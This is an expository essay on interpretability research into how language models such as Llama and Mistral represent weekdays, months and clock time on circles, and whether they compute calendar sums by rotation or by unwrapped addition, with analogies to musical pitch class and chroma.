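No weekday lies between Monday and Tuesday, so when a language model places the weekdays around a circle, only seven points come from the model and the researcher draws the rest. A point a little past Monday could still stand for late on Monday, much as a tone of 453 Hz lies between A4 and A♯4. If the arcs between the days mean nothing, weekdays are just categories in a circular order, more like discrete pitch classes than continuous chroma.

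### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues found weekday and month circles with a search that didn't specify either concept. They used sparse autoencoders, as Lin and Xia later did for music. Each feature in an autoencoder has its own direction. Two directions at right angles can describe any point on a circle, but most points need both, and training penalizes the autoencoder for every feature it uses. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many directions in the plane of the circle. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results.

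Circles appeared for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. They were usually in the second and third directions of greatest variation, because the first reflected how strongly the features were active. The whole shape is therefore closer to a cone.

To test whether the models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to answer such questions.

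The researchers trained a probe to find the circle in activations at the day or month named in the question. They then moved the point on the circle to another day or month and set everything outside the circle to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle from the autoencoder worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, it raised the new answer's score above the old one's by an average of 2.01, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to the task. The model therefore uses the circle to get the starting day or month, but the experiment doesn't show how it counts forward from there.

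Engels and colleagues also tried 2,100 positions inside and outside the circle, at 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre. They concluded from the pattern of answers that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. However, they recorded only the highest-scoring day at each position. With only seven possible answers, the map would have borders between days whether or not the angle is continuous.

Their evidence for continuity came from phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of Mistral, the early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday, as they should if the model represents the week continuously. But they judged this from a plot, without measuring the shifts or testing phrases unrelated to time.

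### Circles from word counts

A model doesn't need to reason about calendars to develop a month circle, because the circle is already present in how often words occur together. Let P_i and P_j be the frequencies of two words, and P_ij the frequency with which they occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues start from the table

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance. The dot products of the word vectors that word2vec learns approximately reproduce the table.

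Now number the months from 0 to 11, and suppose that M_ij depends only on the interval between two months, so that M_ij = C(j − i). Multiplying the table by a wave with k cycles per year gives

Σ_j C(j − i) cos(2πkj/12) = λ_k cos(2πki/12),  where λ_k = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

Multiplying C by this cosine wave gives the same wave scaled by λ_k. Because C is symmetric, the matching sine wave is scaled by the same factor. The table C is therefore a sum of such waves, and each month's vector is made of sines and cosines with amplitudes proportional to √λ_k. If nearby months share the most text, the wave with one cycle per year is the strongest, and plotting the months along the two main directions shows a circle.

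Karkada and colleagues then removed the direct evidence by setting M to zero for every pair of months in counts from English Wikipedia, as if months occurred together only by chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words also depend on the season. "Ski", for example, occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) also obtained a month circle from a small network that was given only which words occurred in each passage, not their order.

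This theory predicts where the twelve months lie, but it doesn't show that anything lies between them. A month circle is still a better candidate for a continuous dimension than a weekday circle, because the season changes gradually and Karkada and colleagues' model gives every seasonal word its own point in the year. "Christmas", for example, could fall between "December" and "January".

### The circle of fifths

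The argument also works for other sets of symbols whose statistics stay the same when they all shift together. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) generalised it to a wide range of symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They confirmed the known result for calendar months on a small Wikipedia sample, where the main circle turned by a median of 31 degrees per month instead of the ideal 30.

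Storan and colleagues then studied how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near one another in 371 Bach chorales. If Bach treated all keys alike, C major would occur near G major as often as D major occurs near A major. They tested this symmetry and a second one, which turns music upside down and so exchanges major and minor chords. They averaged the entries in the table of chord pairs that should be equal under both symmetries, and these averages explained 82% of the variation in the original table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

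The strongest circle in the resulting chord vectors was the circle of fifths, in which C lies next to G and F. The vectors matched the predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.98, but the researchers calculated both from the same counts, and the symmetry almost guarantees a close match. The activations of ChordBERT, a small network trained on chord sequences, showed the same order and are more independent evidence. *Chord Embeddings* had already reported the pattern in 2021, so the new contribution is mainly the explanation.

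The circle of fifths comes from a wave with five cycles per octave. Each semitone moves 150 degrees around the circle, so C and C♯ are far apart. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so C and G are neighbours.

Twelve points on such a circle can't determine what lies between them. A wave with five cycles per octave turns by 150 degrees per semitone. A wave with seven cycles in the opposite direction turns by −210 degrees, which is the same angle, so the two waves agree on all twelve notes. Halfway between C and C♯, however, the first is at 75 degrees and the second is at −105, on the opposite side of the circle. Counts of the twelve named notes can't show which wave is right, but hearing a tone tuned halfway between two notes could.

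### Seven states or a ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether the arcs of the weekday circle have any meaning in a model. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, averaging its activations for each weekday and fitting a smooth closed curve, the ring, through the seven averages.

| Test | If the ring is continuous | If there are seven separate states |
|---|---|---|
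| Move steadily round the ring | The output changes steadily | The output changes in steps |
| Add a clock time to the day | The point moves along the arc | The point stays near its day |
| Express doubt between two days | The point moves to an angle between them | The point stays at the angle of one day |
| Collect weekdays from ordinary text | Points fill the arcs | Points form seven clusters |

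*Predictions for Gupta and colleagues' four tests.*

The first test used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." At the weekday's token in layer 2, the researchers replaced the activation a with

x = a + s(u) − c

where c is the average for the sentence's own day and s(u) is the point at position u on the ring. They then increased u in equal steps and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. The output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, like a staircase with seven steps. When they steered at layer 28, close to the output, it changed much more smoothly.

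They also measured how strongly layer 28 responds to tiny changes at layer 2. Earlier studies had found that a network's ordinary activations can lie in regions where small changes have little effect. Llama had seven such regions, one around each weekday, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

| Direction of the tiny change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
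|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

*Sensitivity between weekdays divided by sensitivity at weekdays, from Gupta and colleagues.*

The large ratios are for movement along the ring. With all directions combined, Llama is only 12% more sensitive between the days than at them, and GPT-2 XL shows almost no difference. The results are good evidence that Llama and Mistral sort positions on the ring into days, but weaker evidence that activations between the days are unnatural. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

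Since the vocabulary contains only seven weekday names, the steps might just reflect competition between those words in the output. To test this, the researchers removed the names from the output before measuring the change. The steps became smaller, but all seven remained.

A staircase also doesn't prove that the early representation is discrete. A pianist asked to name a 453 Hz tone would have to choose A or A♯, even if they heard that it lay between them. Later layers could likewise round a continuous position to the nearest day or month, and the steps did become sharper with depth. The other three tests matter more because they check whether natural inputs fall on the arcs.

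### Time of day

On a continuous weekly ring, each day would take up about 51 degrees, and midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock hours and all seven days, and read the activations at the day's token.

Activations varied with clock time mostly along a single direction, at 88 degrees to the plane that held the weekday circle. That plane contained only 0.2% of the variation between the average activations for different hours. Within the plane, early times moved a weekday's point towards the previous day and late times moved it towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported. But these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the point by similar amounts.

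A small shift could still matter if later layers used it, so the researchers tested its effect on the output. They gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted across 625 ways of writing a time. Moving the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then moved it the same distance in the direction that separates late from early times, excluding any movement along the ring. This shifted the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

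This is much stronger evidence than the original plot. The shifts that Engels and colleagues saw are real, but Llama doesn't seem to use them to determine the time of day. The original plot came from Mistral, though, and Gupta and colleagues report the time-of-day tests only for Llama, so Mistral could in principle differ.

### Uncertainty and ordinary text

The arcs might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering every pair of days and five degrees of preference. They recorded the activations at the final full stop, after the model had read both days.

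As the sentences became less certain, the points moved towards the centre of the ring. When both days were equally likely, the average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when one day was certain. The angle stayed close to that of one of the two days. For days two apart, the average offset from the nearest day was 0.19 of the spacing between adjacent days when one day was certain and 0.22 when both were equally likely.

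The shrinking radius alone would not rule out a mixture of the two days, because mixing also shrinks the radius. On an evenly spaced ring, the midpoint between days two apart is 38% closer to the centre than the days themselves. But a mixture would lie at an angle between the two days, whereas the points formed two groups, each in line with one day. Averaging over both groups would have falsely suggested a point in between. Five other wordings gave the same pattern, although the groups for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly.

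In ordinary text, the ring was clearest at the weekday's own token, and its radius at later tokens was about a tenth as large. The uncertainty result was measured at the end of the sentence, so it describes what the model had carried that far, which may be a simplified copy of what it represented earlier.

To look for other meanings, the researchers collected 49,678 short web excerpts, each ending in a weekday, and analysed 32,799 of them. At first, the points seemed to fill the arcs. Points for the same weekday had a typical spread of 0.65 of the ring's radius, not far below the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

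Most of this spread came from the surrounding text. The researchers replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The spread fell to 0.23 of the radius, and the points formed seven clear clusters. The context had shifted all seven days together without rotating the ring, so a plot of raw activations can show a filled circle even when no single context puts a day in the gap between two adjacent days.

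### Smooth steering near the output

A few months earlier, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues had found smooth changes around the ring in the same Llama model (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, as Gupta and colleagues later did, and a second curve to the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves were strongly correlated (r = 0.99).

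The researchers then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the output passed through the days in order, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes favoured words that aren't days. They scored how far each route strayed from the curve of normal outputs, with lower scores meaning more natural behaviour.

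| Measure | Weekdays, curve | Weekdays, straight line | Months, curve | Months, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distances between outputs | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Departure from normal outputs | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 1.09 |

*Results for Llama 3.1 8B, from Wurgaft and colleagues.*

They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the original curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.75 against 0.32 for months.

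These experiments show that the order of days around the circle affects the output, but seven separate states in the same order would explain most of the results. With seven such states, a curved route from Monday to Thursday would still pass Tuesday and Wednesday, and a straight one would still miss them. The output curve also runs through only seven averages. An even mixture of Monday and Tuesday counts as normal if it lies near the fitted curve, even if the model never produces one. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, describes seven clusters arranged in a circle in both the activations and the outputs.

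Seven separate states would not obviously produce a smooth change between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the late layer, where changes in the activation translate almost directly into scores for the output words. When they used Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, steering the weekday's token at layer 2 produced steps, while steering at layer 28 produced a smooth change.

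That comparison changes the token as well as the layer. The early steering acts on the day named in the question, and the late steering acts on the position where the model is about to answer. The model might represent the question's day and the answer's day differently. Still, the smooth result comes from the late steering, where almost any gradual change would make the probabilities change gradually, so it is poor evidence that the model represents the week as continuous.

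Wurgaft and colleagues mainly argue that the shape of the activations matches the shape of the outputs, and that following it gives better control than a straight line. This doesn't require the arcs to have a meaning of their own. A network they trained to predict video of a car in a valley is a better example of a continuous dimension. The car can be anywhere along the slope, so ordinary inputs fill the curve instead of marking only seven points on it. Moving along the curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted image, while a straight path blurred it.

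Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple concepts that the model names directly in its output, and that they did not steer any intermediate step in its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues tested weekdays, which are a particularly likely case for separate states because there are only seven. Their fitted curve might also miss a more natural route between the days, and the arcs along that route could be less sensitive. Whether the month circle is continuous remains open, because Gupta and colleagues did not test months and Wurgaft and colleagues steered them only near the output.

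### Weekdays compared with chroma

A singer can slide from A to A♯ through every chroma between them, but there is no such continuous transition from Monday to Tuesday in text. The weekday circle is therefore more like the twelve pitch classes in order than the continuous chroma circle.

An audio network's pitch circle could be continuous or made up of twelve separate clusters. Researchers could test this by playing tones a tenth of a semitone apart to the networks that Grasse and Tata trained on piano transcription. If the activations clustered around the twelve notes of the piano, training on fixed notes would have produced pitch classes. If they moved steadily around the circle as the pitch rose, the networks would have something closer to chroma.

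The result for clock time might suggest that Llama has a weekday circle with the hour as its height. To see why this is wrong, write the time since midnight at the start of some Monday, in days, as

D = 7w + d + t/24

where w is the number of complete weeks, d is the weekday from 0 to 6, and t is the hour. The counterpart of pitch height is D, which keeps rising from one Monday to the next. Clock time returns to zero every midnight. On a continuous ring, it would be part of the angle, which is 360° × (d + t/24)/7. Its musical counterpart is how far a tone lies above the nearest named note below it. Llama appears to store this remainder in a direction of its own instead of using it to turn the circle.

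The same result still supports a separation of category, here the weekday, from quantity, here the hour, which runs from early to late within the day. The 88-degree angle between the two could easily arise by chance, so the steering result is better evidence. Steering towards another weekday barely changed the predicted hour, while an equally large move along the late–early direction changed it much more.

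To complete the test, researchers would have to show that moving the activation along the late–early direction leaves the weekday unchanged, but Gupta and colleagues measured only the hour. A test for a counterpart of pitch height would need to compare the same weekday and hour in different weeks, such as noon on two Mondays three weeks apart.

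## Testing whether a model computes with the circle

Twelve separate points on a circle are enough for calendar arithmetic, whether or not the arcs between them represent anything. If January is at 30 degrees, February at 60 and so on, August is at 240. To find what comes six months after August, a network could add half a turn, or 180 degrees, to get 420. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is February. The network would not need to represent 14, the sum of 8 and 6.

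Engels and colleagues changed only the starting day or month in their interventions. The answers would have changed in the same way if the model had read August from the circle, converted it to an 8 and added 6. The results therefore don't establish their claim that the calendar circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in such questions.

### Networks trained only on modular addition

The idea of rotation comes from much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer only on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and began to solve new ones only after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

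The researchers then worked out its method from the weights. The embedding turns each number into sines and cosines with angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 for several whole numbers k. The later parts of the network combine them with the standard identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and its counterpart for sines. Each possible answer c then gets a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos[2πk(a + b − c)/113]

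which is highest when c is the correct remainder. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score 99.8% as high as the right one. With all five weighted equally, it scores only 52% as high. Deleting any of the five waves from the output made the network much worse, while deleting everything else improved it.

This is about as complete an explanation as anyone has of a trained network, but the task did not require the network to represent magnitude. The numbers 7 and 120 are the same modulo 113, so the network had only residue classes to learn. It was like a listener trained only to name pitch classes, never to say which of two notes is higher. Llama, by contrast, learned from ordinary text, where the difference between 2 and 14 usually matters. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use larger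 and more numerous circuits.

A later paper, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), found the same method in networks that multiply modulo a prime. The circles appear only when the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, much as an ordinary logarithm turns equal frequency ratios into equal steps of pitch. A researcher who uses the wrong order can therefore miss a periodic feature, though the order of the months is already known.

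### Signs that the year has a starting point

If a model computes with the circle, finding the month four months after November should be no harder than finding the month four months after January. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours, with offsets of up to two full cycles. They then sorted the questions by the sum of the starting value and the offset before wrapping, counting January and Monday as 1 and midnight as 0.

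| Sum before wrapping | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| In the third cycle | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

*Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on calendar and clock questions, from Feucht and colleagues.*

Some of this decline probably comes from the longer offsets, which are rare in text. With offsets of up to twelve months, the model correctly answered all 66 questions that stay within the year, but only about two thirds of the 78 that cross into the next. Even in this range, the questions that cross have longer offsets on average.

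The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, the same model reached 95% on the same 144 combinations of month and offset when the prompt began with "Let's do some calendar math" and only month names counted as answers. The errors suggest that the model treats January as a starting point, but they don't show how it calculates.

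### Searching for causal subspaces

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program with named variables, in this case the starting month, the offset and the answer. The method then searches for a subspace inside the model that acts like one of these variables. It swaps the contents of a candidate subspace between two prompts and compares the model's answer with the program's answer when only that variable changes. The search adjusts the subspace, but not the network, until the two answers agree as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

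The subspace doesn't have to line up with individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a two-neuron network that rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. Swapping one neuron's value gives the wrong result, but undoing the rotation and then swapping the value along one direction always gives the right one.

A subspace can pass this test even if we are wrong about what it holds. In one of Geiger and colleagues' networks, a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words turned out to hold the two words themselves. Similarly, a subspace that seems to hold the answer to "What month is six months after August?" might hold "August" and "six" but not their sum.

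Feucht and colleagues first swapped whole activations. The offset reached the prompt's final position at layer 15, and the answer appeared there around layer 18. They then ran the subspace search at that position, using 4,096 prompt pairs per task and keeping 512 of them for testing.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
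| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

*Success of subspace swaps around the MLP at layer 18, from Feucht and colleagues.*

After this MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. The MLP had probably combined the month and offset, because the researchers should have been able to swap the month alone if the two were still separate. In plain addition problems, the two numbers were hard to separate even before the MLP.

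The researchers also looked for the calendar circles with the kind of probe that Engels and colleagues used. They found a circle at the month's own token throughout the network, but couldn't reliably find one at the final position until layers 22–25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs. This is only moderate evidence against rotation, because the probes covered just the five directions of greatest variation and could have missed a faint circle.

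### August plus six

The alternative is that Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. If so, the subspace for the answer to a month question should be interchangeable with the subspace for the answer to a plain sum. Feucht and colleagues tested this in both directions.

Moving the result of 6 + 8 into a month question should have made the model answer February, whatever the question was. These swaps succeeded about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they succeeded at least 40% of the time.

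In the other direction, they moved the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, which should have made the model answer 14. Such swaps produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never made a month name more likely.

The swaps produced sums that had not been wrapped at twelve. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but their sums came out as 9 and 21. A circle of twelve puts both sums at the same point, so it can't produce this difference. Even for questions that the model had answered incorrectly, 63% of swaps gave the right sum. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month, such as 30 to June for twenty months after October.

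The unwrapped sum corresponds to pitch height, and the month to pitch class. The sums 2, 14 and 26 are Februaries in successive years, just as A3, A4 and A5 are As in successive octaves. Llama seems to compute the unwrapped sum first and derive the month from it later. This change is easiest to see with hours, because they are also written as numbers. For ten hours after 18:00, a swap in the middle layers should give the unwrapped sum, 28, and a swap in a later layer should give the hour, 4.

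This order also explains why Wurgaft and colleagues could change the answer by moving activations around a circle at layer 28, since the sum had become a day or month by then. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* reports a similar sequence in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Changing the starting month had the most effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the predicted month did in the last third. Those interventions didn't test whether the models add.

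### The circles that Llama does use

Llama seems to calculate by rotation, but on circles unrelated to the calendar. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums and found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions, the unwrapped sums again formed circles.

| Period | August (8) | Six | Their sum (14) | 2 | 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
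| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 144° | 288° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 72° | 144° |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 36° | 252° |
| 50 | 57.6° | 43.2° | 100.8° | 14.4° | 100.8° |
| 12 (calendar circle) | 240° | 180° | 60° | 60° | 180° |

*Ideal angles for August plus six months. On the calendar circle, 14 and 2 coincide. On the circles that divide 100, 14 and 114 coincide.*

The researchers traced much of this addition to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its total. They chose the neurons whose output overlapped most with the subspace for plain sums, setting the cut-off by eye. The neurons fell into six groups, one for each period. The 28 included all 16 neurons that met the same cut-off for months, all 15 for weekdays, and all but one for hours.

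Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. In many neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting value and the other on the offset. One neuron in the period-5 group, for example, responds to starting hours that are multiples of five and to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The identity for cos w(a + b) also requires multiplication. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the angle of the sum.

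Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, and on months with offsets of up to twelve from 81% to 37%. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86% on sums and 78% on months. Removing only the two neurons with a period of 2 shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours, such as from February to January and March. This last removal damaged a periodic category but left the approximate size intact, which is half of a double dissociation.

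Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found another mechanism that serves several tasks, this time in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. It estimates how much text remains before a target length, whether the model is writing a twelve-word sentence or a table.

Steering gave weaker support. For "four months after March", the researchers changed the angles from those for 7 (July) to those for 6 (June), which should make the model answer June. This worked on average, but only when they made the circles ten times their normal radius, and it largely failed for some questions, such as three months after January. Such large changes can produce activations the model would never produce itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem for interventions in general. For months, the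 targets also ran only from 1 to 12, so steering did not test sums that cross into the next year.

### The +100 echo

When Feucht and colleagues made swaps into plain sums, 114 became more likely along with 14, and numbers like 114 were occasionally more likely than the expected number. 14 and 114 have the same position on any circle whose period divides 100.

The slip resembles an octave error, in which a musician names the right note but puts it in the wrong octave. This comparison is an interpretation, and it is limited because an octave error involves one circle, while the echo involves several that line up again only after a hundred steps. The size of the slip still helps identify the circle. If the sum were on a twelve-month calendar circle, the echoes of 14 should be 2, 26 and 38.

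The extra hundred could also come from the prompt that receives the swap. In those prompts, the two numbers to be added ranged from 1 to 100, and about half of the sums are above 100. Some information about the hundreds may lie outside the swapped subspace and remain after the swap. If so, 114 should be more common when the original sum was above 100.

Weekdays fit the account less well. Weekday sums came out four too high in the swaps, so a sum of 6 produced 10. Feucht and colleagues therefore counted Monday as 5 for the swaps in the other direction, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, and they say they can't explain the numbering. They also found mainly periods of 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, which can't distinguish a sum of 3 (Wednesday) from a sum of 13 (Saturday). Since the model answers 92% of weekday questions correctly with offsets of up to seven, it must have some other information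 about size.

### Training a model on the geometry

If Llama relies on these circles, making them more regular should improve its answers. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,074 month questions with sums of up to 96. The original model got 36.3% right.

The researchers trained a small set of added weights on the questions with sums of up to 24. In one version, they trained on the correct months, as usual. In the other, they ignored the model's answers and minimised

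L = L_mean + λL_spread

at layer 18. The first term measures how far the average activation for each starting month and each offset lies from its ideal place on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The second keeps the scatter around those averages close to a chosen level, and λ sets its weight.

| Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% |
| Correct months | 71.9% |
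| Ideal circles | 73.3% |
| The model's own average positions, spread further apart | 61.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| Ideal circles in random planes | 28.4% |
| Ideal circles with the values shuffled | 10.2% |

*Accuracy on month questions with sums of up to 96, from Todd and colleagues.*

Training on the circles alone therefore worked as well as training on the answers. Both the 73.3% and the 71.9% come from the best of many settings. When the researchers chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%. The shuffled and random controls show that the right values have to be in the right planes. However, the result for a line suggests that much of the improvement comes from representing the month and offset more clearly in any form. A more direct test of the rotation hypothesis would use a circle with a period of 12 as the only target.

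When Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles from the trained model into the original one, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised accuracy to 68.9%, and these directions mainly carried the sum. The training had therefore improved the sum outside the planes it targeted. The circles may have been copied too late to help much, since they hold the month and offset at the layer where the model combines them.

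Ordinary training improved the answers only when the added weights were in about the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers. This also complicates the explanation that the model adds correctly and then fails to wrap, because changes to late layers should then help. Perhaps the sums were accurate enough to show up in a swap but too imprecise for the later conversion to a month.

In a second task, the model had to break lines of text at a fixed width, which requires it to count characters. Todd and colleagues used a helix as the target, which combines a circle with a steadily rising line. Training on the helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 8.2 for the circle alone and 8.4 for the line alone. But the circle had a period of 155 characters and the training lines had at most 150, so the circle never completed a turn. Over that range, it worked as a second measure of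 magnitude and did not mark a repeating category.

### Other models and backward questions

The detailed account of addition followed by wrapping covers one model, and Feucht and colleagues do not assume that other models work the same way. They also did not study how Llama turns 14 into February. The 28 neurons mattered for other wordings of the questions too, although the model answered some of those poorly to begin with.

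All the questions also counted forwards. On a calendar circle, four months before July is the same as eight months after it, and crossing January makes no difference in either direction. A model that uses ordinary arithmetic would get 3 for four months before July and could answer March at once. For four months before February it would get −2, which it would have to convert to October. Errors concentrated on backward questions that cross January would be further evidence against rotation.
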